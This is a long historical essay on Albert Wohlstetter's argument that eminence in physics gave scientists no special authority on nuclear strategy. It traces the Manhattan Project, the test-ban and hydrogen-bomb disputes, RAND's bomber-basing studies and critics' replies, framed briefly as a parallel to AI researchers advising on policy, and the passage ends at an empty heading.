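# Albert Wohlstetter's "Strategy and the Natural Scientists" and the policy authority of AI researchers

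## How physicists came to advise on nuclear policy, and who Wohlstetter was

"Strategy and the Natural Scientists" is an essay by the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1913–1997). Columbia University Press published it in 1964 in *Scientists and National Policy-Making*, a collection edited by Robert Gilpin and Christopher Wright. The scientists were mainly physicists, with some chemists, who had built nuclear weapons or campaigned against them and then advised governments and the public on nuclear policy. Wohlstetter argued that skill in physics gave them no special authority on nuclear strategy. AI researchers now advise governments on AI policy and risk, some on the strength of having built the systems, so the same doubt can arise about them.

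Technical authority is the standing to be believed on how a technology works and what it can do, while policy authority is the standing to be followed on what a government should do about it. For example, a physicist can say when an underground nuclear test is too small for instruments to detect. Wohlstetter and the physicists disagreed about how far knowledge of the instruments should count in deciding whether to sign a treaty banning such tests.

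### From the Manhattan Project to the White House

Physicists had little to do with high-level policy before the Second World War. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, changed that within a few years, though politicians did not at first welcome physicists' advice. Kurt Gottfried recounts in *Physicists in Politics* that Niels Bohr took his thoughts on the bomb's political consequences to Winston Churchill before Hiroshima, and Churchill harshly rebuffed him.

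Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later drafted the letter from Albert Einstein to President Roosevelt that led to the American bomb. According to William Lanouette (2009), in *Scientists and Politicians*, Szilard believed that scientists had rational powers that could clarify public questions. In the spring of 1945 he tried and failed to persuade James Byrnes, President Truman's representative on the secret committee that was deciding how to use the bomb. He then helped draft the Franck Report of June 1945, named after the physicist James Franck. Its signers asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to the world on uninhabited ground before using it on Japan, and to seek international control of it. (Lanouette lists seven signers, but accounts of the number vary.) Physicists disagreed about how to use the bomb before the public knew it existed. Enrico Fermi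 and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who were advising Byrnes's committee, favoured a surprise attack on Japanese cities, and the government followed that policy.

After the war, the atomic scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They also lobbied Congress. As Sarah Bridger shows in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (2011), they had three aims: a demonstration of the bomb in place of an attack, the sharing of information with the Allies, and civilian control of atomic energy under international rules. They achieved part of the third, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, but Lanouette notes that a military liaison committee came to dominate weapons policy.

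Bridger found that these scientists thought mostly in terms of personal responsibility. They believed that because they had made the weapons, they owed it to everyone else to work for control of them. That was a good reason to speak up, but not a reason for others to think their advice was sound. Szilard's own proposals ranged widely. In January 1944 he recommended seizing all the world's uranium, by force if necessary. In a 1961 piece of fiction that he meant at least half seriously, he sketched a scheme in which Russians would man fortresses under American cities mined with hydrogen bombs, and Americans would do the same in Russia.

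The next quarrel was about the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the ones dropped on Japan. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee, the Atomic Energy Commission's panel of scientists, advised against a crash programme to build it. Edward Teller, the physicist who pushed hardest for the weapon, thought that somebody would develop it sooner or later and that the United States should be first. Truman sided with Teller. In 1954 the Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, which left the profession more bitterly divided than before. The episode is not an entirely clear case of scientists agreeing on the facts and differing on policy, because in the early stages nobody knew whether the bomb would work. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had the job of calculating whether it was possible.

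In October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. President Eisenhower responded by bringing scientists into the White House through the President's Science Advisory Committee, or PSAC. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel write in *Advice and Dissent* (1974) that the new arrangements were meant to give the President and the Budget Bureau independent technical advice to weigh against the sometimes self-serving recommendations of government agencies. The scientists' formal authority was only technical, but Hans Bethe, I. I. Rabi and other members used their position to press Eisenhower towards a ban on nuclear tests. Bridger thinks the science advisers were arguably responsible for Eisenhower's support of a testing moratorium and of the negotiations that began in 1958. Scientists gained government funding as well as access. Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific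 adviser to the British Ministry of Defence, wrote in *Scientists and Government* (1964) that American federal spending on science, most of it for defence and space, made up nearly 15 per cent of a budget of a hundred billion dollars.

The test ban is the clearest example of physicists agreeing on the physics but not on the policy. The physicist Albert Latter had worked out that a small bomb set off inside a large underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock so weakly that the instruments of the day could not detect it. Herman Wolk, a historian at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (the Air Force's nuclear bomber force), wrote in *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1962) that scientists were unanimous that the "big hole" would work. Bethe still wanted the treaty. He had sat with Soviet scientists at the talks in Geneva, judged them sincere,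 and thought the political gains outweighed the risk of cheating. Teller thought that nobody could police or enforce such a treaty and that it would make American security depend on Soviet truthfulness.

In 1961, about a year after Bethe published that judgement, the Soviet Union resumed testing. Wolk, who was not neutral, treats this as significant. It does count somewhat against Bethe's reading of Soviet intentions, though the Soviet government had broken a voluntary moratorium, not a treaty. It has no bearing on his physics. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, played a large part in bringing it about on the American side. The three governments settled the problem of the big hole by leaving underground tests out of the ban.

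### Gilpin's three schools

In *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962), Robert Gilpin, later Wohlstetter's editor, argued that the scientists in these quarrels fell into three schools of thought. Charles Ferguson summarises the three schools in a Federation of American Scientists essay with the same title.

The control school began with the Franck Report. The school's members, including the chemist Linus Pauling, put international control of nuclear weapons first and wanted it backed by inspection.

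Oppenheimer's position was finite containment. From the late 1940s, he and others believed that the United States needed nuclear weapons to contain the Soviet Union, but they were reluctant to keep building bigger ones and wanted to keep seeking an agreement in the meantime. Their position overlapped with that of the control school. Oppenheimer had led the drafting of the American plan for international control in 1946. In September 1947, he told the National War College that the plan's proposals were sound but that the basis for them was disappearing, because American and Soviet interests and ways of life were so deeply at odds.

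Teller and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley led the infinite containment school, which held that control could work only in a completely open world. Because the Soviet Union was a closed society, they believed the arms race would continue until the political differences behind it were settled, and that the United States had to stay in it. Many in this school were also the strongest advocates of declassifying nuclear secrets, provided that the peaceful nations first had firm guarantees or enough weapons.

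Pauling, Oppenheimer and Teller agreed on how fission works but differed over what Soviet leaders wanted, whether a closed state would keep its word, and which risks were worth running. In 1949 the members of the General Advisory Committee had argued that holding back on the hydrogen bomb would show that America sincerely wished to end the arms race. That is a prediction about how foreign governments would interpret American restraint, and a physicist's training is not much help in making it. If knowledge of physics had been enough to settle nuclear policy, the people who knew the most physics should have moved closer to agreement over fifteen years, and they had not.

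The scientists' disagreements do not show that they had nothing to offer, or that another profession would have agreed more. Gilpin concluded only that governments should set scientists of opposed political views against one another, and have technical and policy experts work together on a single problem for months at a time.

### Wohlstetter and RAND

Wohlstetter's early career had little to do with nuclear strategy. Robert Zarate describes it in his admiring but detailed introduction to Zarate and Sokolski (2009), *Nuclear Heuristics*. Wohlstetter studied mathematical logic at City College in New York, then logic and the philosophy of science at Columbia, but never finished his doctorate. Charles Sanders Peirce, the nineteenth-century American philosopher of science, influenced him most. He also held a fellowship for bringing modern mathematics into economics. During the war he worked for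 the War Production Board and managed quality control in a factory. Afterwards he helped run a company that tried and failed to mass-produce prefabricated houses. His wife Roberta already worked at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, and in 1951 she introduced him to Charles Hitch, the head of its economics division. Hitch hired him as a part-time consultant.

The Air Force set up RAND, a research organisation, to retain wartime scientific talent, and remained its main client. RAND became the best-known home of the civilian strategists, analysts from outside the armed forces who studied nuclear war and deterrence. The New York Review of Books described them as people trained in economics, mathematics and even statistics who had turned to theories of defence.

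Their characteristic tool was systems analysis, which compares whole military systems by their cost, their performance and the enemy's likely response. Wohlstetter's first large project is an example. In May 1951 Hitch passed him a question from the Air Force about where the Strategic Air Command should base its bombers overseas. The existing plan was to move them in a crisis from about 30 bases in the United States to about 70 installations abroad, half of them large and expensive. Wohlstetter at first took the question for a routine logistics problem. Then he noticed that a base close to the Soviet Union would let bombers reach their targets quickly and cheaply but would also put them within easy reach of a Soviet attack.

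He could not resolve that in the abstract, so he and his colleagues looked at the geography. The team included two economists, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, and an aeronautical engineer, Robert Lutz, and they consulted physicists, airmen and intelligence analysts. They measured the distance from each possible base to the targets, to the best points of entry into Soviet territory, to sources of supply in the United States, and to Soviet airfields. They then worked out how changes in those distances would affect the cost of extending the bombers' range, the number of aircraft that Soviet fighters would shoot down, the cost of supply, and the losses on the ground if the Soviet Union struck first. In March 1953 they reported that the bombers should stay in the United States and use overseas bases mainly for refuelling, which was cheaper and safer than the existing plan. By the end of the year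 the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion.

Wohlstetter later described the method in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* (1968) as a mixture of mathematical models and "grubby, highly specific empirical work", with natural and social scientists working closely together. He also explained how to reach a firm answer when much is uncertain. The analyst settles every doubtful assumption in favour of the plan he suspects is bad. If that plan still loses by a wide margin, the uncertainty no longer matters much to the choice.

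In a second study, finished in 1956, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and Rowen looked directly at surprise attack. American planners had expected the Soviet Union to bomb cities and industry in a large raid that would give plenty of warning. The team instead considered a small raid that would fly low around the radar network and catch American bombers on the ground. They found that the Strategic Air Command needed hours, sometimes days, to bring crews, aircraft and bombs together. They added that they did not think an attack was coming. The terms "first strike" and "second strike" come from this work.

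Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. John Loosbrock, an Air Force magazine editor, wrote in his introduction to the 1959 reprint of Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence depends on "what we would have left". A country with a thousand bombers parked in the open may be able to launch a powerful first strike but have almost no ability to retaliate after being attacked. An attacker who can destroy those bombers on the ground has much less to fear from them, and might be tempted to try in a bad enough crisis.

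Wohlstetter wrote *The Delicate Balance of Terror* at RAND in 1958 and published it in *Foreign Affairs* the following January. Most people who wrote about defence believed that once both sides had nuclear weapons, neither would dare to use them. Wohlstetter argued that this kind of deterrence was neither automatic nor easy to achieve. Retaliatory forces have to run safely in peacetime without a false alarm setting them off. If the enemy attacks, they have to survive and receive an order to respond. They must then reach enemy territory, get through its air defences and destroy targets that may be deep underground.

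Physics and engineering bear on nearly all of this. Paul Weidlinger, an engineer working with the RAND team, designed a missile silo to withstand a blast pressure of 200 pounds per square inch, when the accepted limit was 30 or 40. But how strong a silo needed to be depended partly on what Soviet planners chose to build and where they aimed it.

Natural scientists were on both sides of this question. In 1954 Eisenhower asked a panel under James Killian, the president of MIT, to study surprise attack, and its scientists and engineers also found weaknesses in the bomber bases and urged the Air Force to harden them. But two of the opinions that Wohlstetter attacked in 1958 came from famous physicists. Oppenheimer had compared the two powers to scorpions in a bottle, and Patrick Blackett, a British Nobel laureate, held that strategic air power had probably already abolished global war. Blackett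 replied in print in 1962, so the argument was well under way before Wohlstetter turned it into a general one about scientists and their authority.

### The essay and its dates

The published record suggests that "Strategy and the Natural Scientists" dates from 1963 or 1964, though some citations give 1962. Wohlstetter's first article on the theme, "Scientists, Seers, and Strategy", came out in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1963. Zarate, who worked from Wohlstetter's private papers, also lists an unpublished book-length manuscript with the same title from about 1963, and nothing on the theme from 1962. "Strategy and the Natural Scientists" followed as a chapter in the Gilpin and Wright volume. James McCamy reviewed the volume for the *American Political Science Review* in 1964, and Avery Leiserson also dates it to that year in *Scientists and the Policy Process* (1965). The 1962 date may come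 from confusion with Gilpin's own book, though Wohlstetter could have circulated a draft that year. Zuckerman wrote in June 1964 that an expanded version of the chapter would soon appear as a book, presumably the manuscript that Zarate lists.

RAND dismissed Wohlstetter in 1963, after his colleague Bernard Brodie accused him of a security violation, and he moved to the University of Chicago the following year. The volume containing Wohlstetter's essay also has a chapter by Brodie on the civilian strategists, and essays by Warner Schilling, Don K. Price, Robert Wood, Wallace Sayre and Harvey Brooks. As far as Zuckerman could tell, Brooks was the only one of the ten contributors who belonged to the circle of scientists then advising the US government.

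## Wohlstetter's case against the physicists' authority on strategy

Wohlstetter presented his argument about scientists in talks at Columbia University about a year before he published it. The *Register of the Albert J. and Roberta Wohlstetter papers* (Mukherjee, Jacobs and colleagues, 2001) lists remarks titled "Scientists, Seers and Strategy" that he gave at a Columbia seminar on 12 March 1962. He had spoken to the same seminar five weeks earlier about scientists who take part in government, and he returned in October for a conference on scientists and public policy. Columbia's press later published the chapter, so these talks are a likely source of the 1962 date in some citations.

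Others made similar complaints. In October 1962, Wolk wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine that scientists think about politics with as much passion as anyone else, and that their political advice should be tested by logic. Wohlstetter's argument, however, would apply even to dispassionate, unbiased scientists.

### The argument in steps

Taken together, several of Wohlstetter's texts on this theme other than the 1964 chapter make an argument with five premises. The chapter may order or word the steps differently.

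1. Some distinguished scientists argue about strategy by appealing to their scientific standing more than by investigating the question. Zarate and Sokolski give this as Wohlstetter's complaint and refer readers to the 1963 article, "Scientists, Seers, and Strategy".
2. Strategic decisions depend on costs, military operations and politics as well as on technology. This comes from *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, the 1968 paper that RAND published.
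3. Strategic decisions also depend on hostile governments, which can change their plans to defeat one's own. Nature does not do that. The 1968 paper contrasts natural with man-made obstacles, and the application to physicists is an inference from it.
4. Nobody can see far into the future of technology, still less of military and political affairs. Wohlstetter (1963), in *Technology, Prediction, and Disorder*, a law review article, is the source for this.
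5. Scientific eminence has gone with opposite views on strategy. Wohlstetter's example, in a 1985 letter to The New York Review of Books, is Patrick Blackett, who he said had held two opposite views himself.

Wohlstetter concludes that a reputation in physics gives no special reason to follow a scientist's advice on strategy. People should judge the advice by the study behind it. His argument does not dispute physicists' authority on technical questions, such as how bombs work.

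### What physics leaves open

Wohlstetter's contrast between authority and investigation probably owes something to Peirce, whose essay "The Fixation of Belief" (1877) he often cited. In it, Peirce compares several ways of settling an opinion and prefers scientific investigation to the others, including reliance on authority. On this view, a physicist who offers a Nobel Prize as grounds for a belief about Soviet intentions has stopped doing science, even if the belief is true.

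Missile accuracy illustrates how far physics can go in answering strategic questions. The distance at which an explosion will crush a hardened target, such as a missile silo, grows roughly with the cube root of the explosion's power. As Zarate and Sokolski note, making a missile ten times more accurate is therefore about as effective against such a target as making its warhead a thousand times more powerful.

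The cube-root rule could not settle whether a government should build very accurate missiles. In 1975 a Pentagon planning study that influenced Wohlstetter recommended such weapons, with small nuclear warheads or none, because they could destroy military targets and spare cities. The study acknowledged that having them might also make conflict more likely. Many supporters of arms control opposed them because they expected a new arms race. People on both sides could accept the rule, but it could not show whether Soviet leaders would find a limited American threat easier to believe, or whether an American president would find it easier to carry out.

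Politics can also alter the engineering requirements. At the start of the 1950s the United States had the right to use bases in two dozen or more countries, and some of those governments were likely to withdraw permission. Wohlstetter pointed out in the 1968 paper that losing bases could change the number of bombers and tankers needed as much as a change in engine fuel consumption. An aeronautical engineer can supply the fuel figure, but someone else has to judge whether an allied government will still be friendly in seven years.

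Wohlstetter criticised Blackett more specifically than any other physicist. According to the 1985 letter, Blackett attacked Bernard Brodie after Hiroshima as an enthusiast for strategic bombing and held that "a determined people will learn to stand atomic bombardment", as the Germans had learned to stand ordinary bombing. In 1956, Blackett wrote that if strategic air power really had abolished global war, as most people then thought, the urgent question was how little the West needed to spend on it. By 1961, Wohlstetter wrote, Blackett had gone to the opposite extreme from his view after Hiroshima and was relying on American threats to bomb Soviet cities.

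This example is weaker than Wohlstetter made it look. Both powers acquired hydrogen bombs between Blackett's earlier and later views, and a reasonable person could think that a nation might endure a few atomic bombs but not a hydrogen bomb on every large city. Because the technical facts had changed, Blackett's change of mind does not clearly show that the same physics can support two policies. *A U. S. Physicist's Reply to Professor Blackett*, printed in *Scientific American* in March 1949, is a better example. It argued that a sudden air attack on military objectives would be decisive in any future war. The physicist and Blackett were writing within a few years of each other about the same kind of bomb. Bethe and Teller's dispute over the nuclear test ban is a better example still, because they agreed about the physics of hidden tests.

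### Predictions tied to urgent remedies

Wohlstetter warned about forecasts in *Technology, Prediction, and Disorder*, a speech he gave at Vanderbilt University in April 1963. "We are in the dark about the future of science and technology", he said, and more so about the long-term future of military and political affairs. He concluded that people should be very sceptical of a sweeping prediction tied to a demand for sweeping and urgent action. His examples were "Destroy the Russians or they'll destroy us" and "Disarm or face world annihilation". Both pair a predicted catastrophe with a demand for drastic action, but they recommend opposite policies, so that pattern alone cannot be a good reason for either policy.

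The whole case for an extreme remedy, such as a preventive war, depends on a prediction of how likely catastrophe is without it. Suppose the remedy itself carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe is otherwise certain, the remedy cuts the risk by four-fifths, but if the chance is otherwise 5 per cent, the remedy quadruples it. The prediction concerns distant political events, where the evidence is thinnest.

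C. P. Snow, the British novelist and former research scientist, had claimed that scientists possess unusual foresight. In 1960 he warned that nuclear war within ten years was close to certain unless governments restricted the weapons. This closely fits Wohlstetter's description, though the passage in the Vanderbilt speech does not name Snow. The two powers went on building weapons, and there was no nuclear war by 1970. That failure counts heavily against such a confident forecast, but it was the forecast of one man, who had long since left the laboratory. Wohlstetter did answer Snow by name in the 1985 letter, but on a narrower subject. He denied that game theory, the mathematics of choices between opponents, had played any role in his bomber study.

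He was also wary of the physicists' religious language. In *Perspective on Nuclear Energy*, which RAND published in 1968, he recalled that I. I. Rabi had spoken of the day of judgment and Oppenheimer of sin. In the week of Hiroshima, Enrico Fermi had said only that it would be nice if it could cure the common cold. Wohlstetter thought the dangers of nuclear war were very real, but he objected that talk of Armageddon suggests a single final choice between good civilian uses and bad military ones, and decisions about nuclear energy do not come in that form.

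Scepticism of this kind can lead people to dismiss urgent warnings that are true. Wohlstetter himself had issued an urgent warning in his 1956 report on surprise attack. Unlike the warnings he doubted, it made fifty or so recommendations that depended little on a forecast of war. One of them was Fail-Safe, a procedure under which bombers would take off on an uncertain warning, fly to a set point and turn back unless they received an explicit order to continue. The procedure was worth having even if an attack was unlikely, because the bombers would escape destruction on the ground if the alarm was real and could return to base if it was false.

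Wohlstetter thought some prediction was possible, and in the 1968 paper he put the useful range of his own studies at ten or fifteen years. A well-confirmed technical idea takes about that long to pass through development and manufacture into large-scale use, so an analyst can see some changes coming. In 1951 and 1952 he and his colleagues could tell that ballistic missiles might be part of the opposing forces in the 1960s, and by 1953 they could tell that they would be. Beyond ten or fifteen years, he wrote, the possibilities multiply very fast.

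### Opposed systems and the bomber base

Wohlstetter used the term "opposed system" for a combination of equipment and people whose results depend on an adversary who adapts to it. He contrasted it with a telephone network or the Japanese express railway, whose designers have to cope mainly with storms, earthquakes and difficult ground, and for whom sabotage is only a minor worry. Unlike an earthquake, a hostile air force studies the system and looks for its weakest point.

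An example with invented numbers shows the effect. An air force with a fixed budget can buy 100 bombers if it keeps them at a base near the enemy. If it keeps them at home, it must also pay to refuel them in flight and can buy only 60. If it keeps them at home in blast-resistant shelters, it can buy only 45. In every case, enemy defences shoot down a fifth of the bombers that take off.

If the enemy never attacks the bases, the nearby base is by far the best. Now suppose the enemy notices how close the base is and prepares a surprise bomber raid, which destroys 70 per cent of the aircraft there, 20 per cent of those in the open at home and 10 per cent of those in shelters. Later the enemy acquires long-range missiles, which arrive with almost no warning. They destroy 80 per cent of the unsheltered aircraft at either place and 30 per cent of those in shelters. The table gives the number of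 bombers that reach their targets.

| What the enemy does | Nearby base | Home base | Home base with shelters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the bases alone | 80 | 48 | 36 |
| Raids them with bombers | 24 | 38 | 32 |
| Strikes them with missiles | 16 | 10 | 25 |

A different base is best for each enemy choice, even though the bombers are the same. Against the bomber raid, the nearby base outperforms the open home base only if it loses less than 52 per cent of its aircraft on the ground. An analyst who assumed a passive enemy would have recommended the arrangement that does worst against the raid. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter blamed much Western confidence on "ignoring the full range of sensible enemy plans".

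Wohlstetter's own recommendations changed with the threat in much the same way. As he recalled in the 1985 letter, his first study rejected aircraft shelters for the 1950s, when the threat came from bombers. The second study, which dealt with missiles, called for shelters and underground silos. In his 1954 sketch of the idea, he predicted that more accurate missiles would make such hardening inadequate after the 1960s.

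The table looks like game theory, but the theory doesn't help with the hard part, which is filling it in. The real force consisted mainly of about 1,500 B-47 jets, which could fly out 2,100 nautical miles and return. Their targets lay between about 3,000 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from American bases. Losses rose unevenly with distance because defences were stronger in some places than in others. Wohlstetter's team used equations they could solve on a slide rule, computer simulations for some parts, and a lot of ordinary arithmetic about costs, fuel, crews and repairs.

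Wohlstetter also proposed this way of working as a remedy for the misuse of scientific authority. He thought people from several disciplines, including natural scientists, should study a particular decision together, and should invent new options as well as compare existing ones. They should also question the government's aims, which often conflict. In his view, no one should accept these aims as "the final deliverances of authority or intuition". A study might show that pursuing one aim defeats another, or that an aim is not worth what it would take to achieve.

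Wohlstetter's model is the bomber study. Besides the economists and the aeronautical engineer, its team had a civil engineer who had built overseas bases. Four members had served in the armed forces, one of them as a bombardier in combat. The team worked for two years before issuing a summary, then gave 92 briefings in 1953, many of them to officers who could check the details and whose lives might depend on the answer. Wohlstetter himself claimed, in a quarrel more than thirty years later, that the new arrangement saved some nine billion dollars at 1953 prices.

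### Whether physicists judge worse than other people

The claim that knowing physics is not enough for good judgement about strategy is easily confused with the stronger claim that physicists judge strategy worse than other people do. Finding physicists who agree on the physics but recommend incompatible policies is enough to establish the weaker claim, because they cannot all be right. Establishing the stronger one would require giving physicists, soldiers, economists and diplomats the same questions and the same information, then counting their mistakes.

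Wohlstetter's examples support the modest claim but barely support the bolder one. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* he listed people who thought that nuclear deterrence was automatic or easy. The list, as Zarate and Sokolski quote it, has eleven names, including Winston Churchill, Henry Kissinger, the diplomat George Kennan, the French writer Raymond Aron, two French generals and a British admiral. Blackett is the only natural scientist on it. In 1946 Brodie, a civilian strategist, had assumed that cities would be the main targets of atomic bombs, as had military planners. The American physicist who answered Blackett in 1949 was already writing about attacks on military objectives.

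Soldiers could misjudge an enemy just as badly. In a footnote to the same essay, Wohlstetter quoted Air Chief Marshal Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, the British commander in the Far East, who found "a reassuring state of uncertainty in Japan" on 3 December 1941, four days before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Physicists had also helped to develop the kind of work that Wohlstetter recommended. In his 1968 paper, he traces systems analysis to the operational research of the Second World War, in which scientists studied how to use radar against bombers and how to search for submarines. Wohlstetter acknowledged in 1985 that Blackett was good at this work. Operational research mostly looked for better ways to use existing equipment in the near term, whereas the bomber study was about which forces and bases to have years later. Blackett's wartime experience therefore gave him some preparation for judging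 nuclear strategy, though it did not make his judgments correct.

The case against deferring to physicists can succeed even if they are no worse at judging strategy than other advisers. Suppose a physicist and a diplomat are each right about Soviet behaviour six times in ten, but a senator, impressed by the atomic bomb, believes the physicist nine times in ten. The senator is making a mistake by trusting the physicist more than that record justifies.

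Even if physics is not enough to settle questions of strategy, it doesn't follow that physicists have no special authority. Technical knowledge sometimes rules a policy out or makes a new one possible. Weidlinger's silo design, for example, made protecting missiles underground a serious option, which political judgement could not have done. On such points a government should give the engineer or physicist extra weight, even when the point decides the policy. Wohlstetter's argument supports only the narrower conclusion that this extra weight should not extend beyond the technical question.

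Wohlstetter did not always keep to this himself. In 1985 he answered Solly Zuckerman's criticism of the bomber study partly by comparing credentials. He wrote that his team's qualifications compared rather well with those Zuckerman had brought to choosing bombing targets in the Second World War, which were a training in medicine and a study of the sex life of apes. But Wohlstetter had worked in mathematical logic and prefabricated housing before he studied bombers, and if he could learn the subject by working on it, so could a zoologist or a physicist.

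## Replies to Wohlstetter, and the strategists' own record

Zuckerman had objected to Wohlstetter's argument long before their 1985 quarrel. In his June 1964 review of the Gilpin and Wright volume, he called the chapter "petulant and eloquent" and complained that its British targets, Blackett, Bertrand Russell and C. P. Snow, did not represent the thousands of scientists who worked for government departments. He also found no evidence in it that scientists make worse policy than economists or students of politics. Zuckerman had his own position as a scientific adviser to protect, but this last point was fair, because a government that stops deferring to physicists on strategy needs to know whether the strategists have a better record.

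Alan Waterman, the retired director of the National Science Foundation, reviewed the volume in *Science* the same month. According to Leiserson, Waterman insisted that scientists and outsiders form quite different pictures of how scientists behave in government. He added that most natural scientists would rather write about "science" in policy-making than about "scientists". Outsiders can misread a committee of physicists. But someone writing about science would not have to ask whether particular scientists had given bad advice, which was what Wohlstetter wanted to know.

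Leiserson, a political scientist, was more impressed by the chapter. In a note to his paper, he cited Wohlstetter and Brodie as ample evidence that scientific judgement is fallible and limited in policy situations. This modest conclusion does not answer Zuckerman's question.

### What the scientists could say for themselves

People who understand a technology often foresee its consequences before anyone else. In March 1945, four months before the first atomic test, Szilard wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt. According to CERN Courier, he noted that most thinking about the bomb concerned its use in the current war, and predicted that the bomb would matter far more in the years afterwards. Technical knowledge also helped with at least one forecast about a rival government, because the forecast depended heavily on how hard a bomb is to make, which physicists were well placed to judge.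 According to Stanford University Press' *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, most experts thought the Soviet Union might need four or five years to build a bomb, and it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Scientists can also notice options that professional analysts have left out. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had served on the President's Science Advisory Committee, argued this in a letter printed in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). He thought military analysts tended to study one or two alternatives in depth and ignore the rest. For years they had compared mixes of anti-submarine forces while almost completely neglecting mines, and they had compared radars for bombing blind without considering bombing by accurate navigation. In his experience, physical scientists often supplied the missing alternatives and warned of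 defects that nobody had noticed. Garwin was defending his own profession, but his examples are specific enough to check.

Garwin also objected to a complaint by Alain Enthoven, who had led the Pentagon's systems analysts, that it was difficult to get "strictly scientific advice from the scientists". Garwin replied that a doctorate in physics is no reason to ignore the judgement someone has acquired over decades of managing military technology. Wohlstetter, who had learned about bombers on the job, could have accepted that point. It means that his argument does not justify dismissing an adviser just for being a physicist.

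Scientists have the same right as other citizens to argue about the goals of policy. Nuclear policy depends partly on what risks a country should run and whom it should be prepared to kill, and training in economics doesn't prepare people for those questions any better than training in physics does.

Szilard wanted much more than this. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) describes his plan, dating from the 1920s, for a "Bund", an order of gifted and almost monastic young people who would hold key positions and guide society. He believed political problems were rarely as deep as the scientific ones physicists had recently solved, and that the same kind of discussion could solve them. Wohlstetter's argument works well against that belief, but the scientists' case doesn't depend on the belief.

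### The strategists' claim to be scientific

Bernard Brodie, one of the first civilian strategists, made the case for them in his chapter of the 1964 volume. In *The Development of Nuclear Strategy*, he recalled that he published the first analytical paper on the military implications of nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1945, when few other civilians were interested.

According to Zuckerman, Brodie credited non-scientists with a scientific method for analysing strategy and making decisions, and described their relations with their military clients as on the whole "thoroughly good and mutually profitable". Zuckerman found the account of the method vague and suspected that it had little in common with what natural scientists do. He wrote that the strategic analysts seemed a more secretive lot of witch-doctors than any group of scientists. Good relations with clients are also weak evidence of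 good advice, since an adviser can satisfy a client and still be wrong.

In the same year the political scientist Philip Green, in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, accused the strategists of borrowing authority from a science that did not support their conclusions, as Wohlstetter had accused the physicists of doing. His targets included Wohlstetter, Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling. He wrote that a casual reader of their work would conclude that anyone who opposed nuclear deterrence must be biased or ignorant.

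Green's criticism of game theory was fairly technical. The theory requires an analyst to put a number on each outcome, and nobody knows how to do that for national survival. Nuclear war is also a game that both sides can lose, and for such games the theory often gives a range of possible bargains instead of one best strategy. Choosing among them would require a full psychological and economic profile of both opponents.

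Schelling had tried to get around this with experiments. In one, two people who could not communicate each divided $100 into two piles, and kept their shares only if their divisions matched. An equal split was the obvious choice, and people often agreed. Schelling thought that hostile governments might similarly settle on obvious limits, such as not using nuclear weapons in a small war. Green objected that the players shared a culture and had almost nothing at stake. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch ran similar experiments with something closer to real hostility, he tentatively reached the opposite conclusion.

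Green criticised Kahn most harshly. Kahn's work on civil defence drew on a 1958 RAND study, and his estimates of the deaths from a "likely" nuclear attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million. He also admitted that the study had not looked at how the effects of an attack would interact.

This criticism applies much less to Wohlstetter's bomber study, which measured distances and itemised costs. But Green's point about values does apply to him. To call deterrence the rational policy, an analyst has to know what Americans value and how much, which a study of air bases cannot establish.

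Green also claimed that any competent intellectual could follow the debate about strategy, apart from the classified material. But access to that material gave the strategists much of their advantage over outsiders, and in the late 1950s some of the most important of it was wrong.

### Two races that were not there

The Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957. Daniel Ellsberg, who went to work at RAND the following summer, writes in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that in secret estimates at the time, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961, or even by 1959 if it hurried, and thousands later in the decade. By his account, a new intelligence estimate in 1961 put the number at four, all at one unprotected site. The United States had about forty, so the missile gap was ten to one in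 America's favour.

Ellsberg wrote that the new figure invalidated nearly all the classified studies he had read or worked on. It also undermined his belief that Soviet leaders were determined to conquer the world, since they had passed up their only chance, in the years around 1960, to build a missile force that could disarm the United States. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he said his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

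The intelligence agencies made the original mistake. RAND's analysts then spent years working on the danger it implied, and Ellsberg remembers nearly all of them as obsessed with that danger. Wohlstetter's general question, whether American forces could survive a surprise attack, was worth asking however many missiles the Soviets had, but its urgency depended heavily on that number.

The physicists had made a similar mistake about Germany. Szilard pressed for an American bomb because he feared Hitler would get one first, a reasonable fear in 1939, just after chemists in Berlin had discovered fission. In 1942 the German government decided against a full-scale project because it expected a bomb to take three or four years and needed the materials and labour elsewhere. Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned there was no German bomb to deter and left the Manhattan Project. According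 to Ellsberg, no other scientist resigned for that reason.

In both cases the experts were right that the weapons, fission bombs and long-range missiles, were possible, but wrong about what a hostile government had decided to do. Wohlstetter was right that studying physics does not teach people to judge what a government has decided. But this was much closer to the strategists' own profession, and many of them were wrong too, despite having better access to secret intelligence than Szilard had in 1939.

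### The missile-defence dispute of 1969

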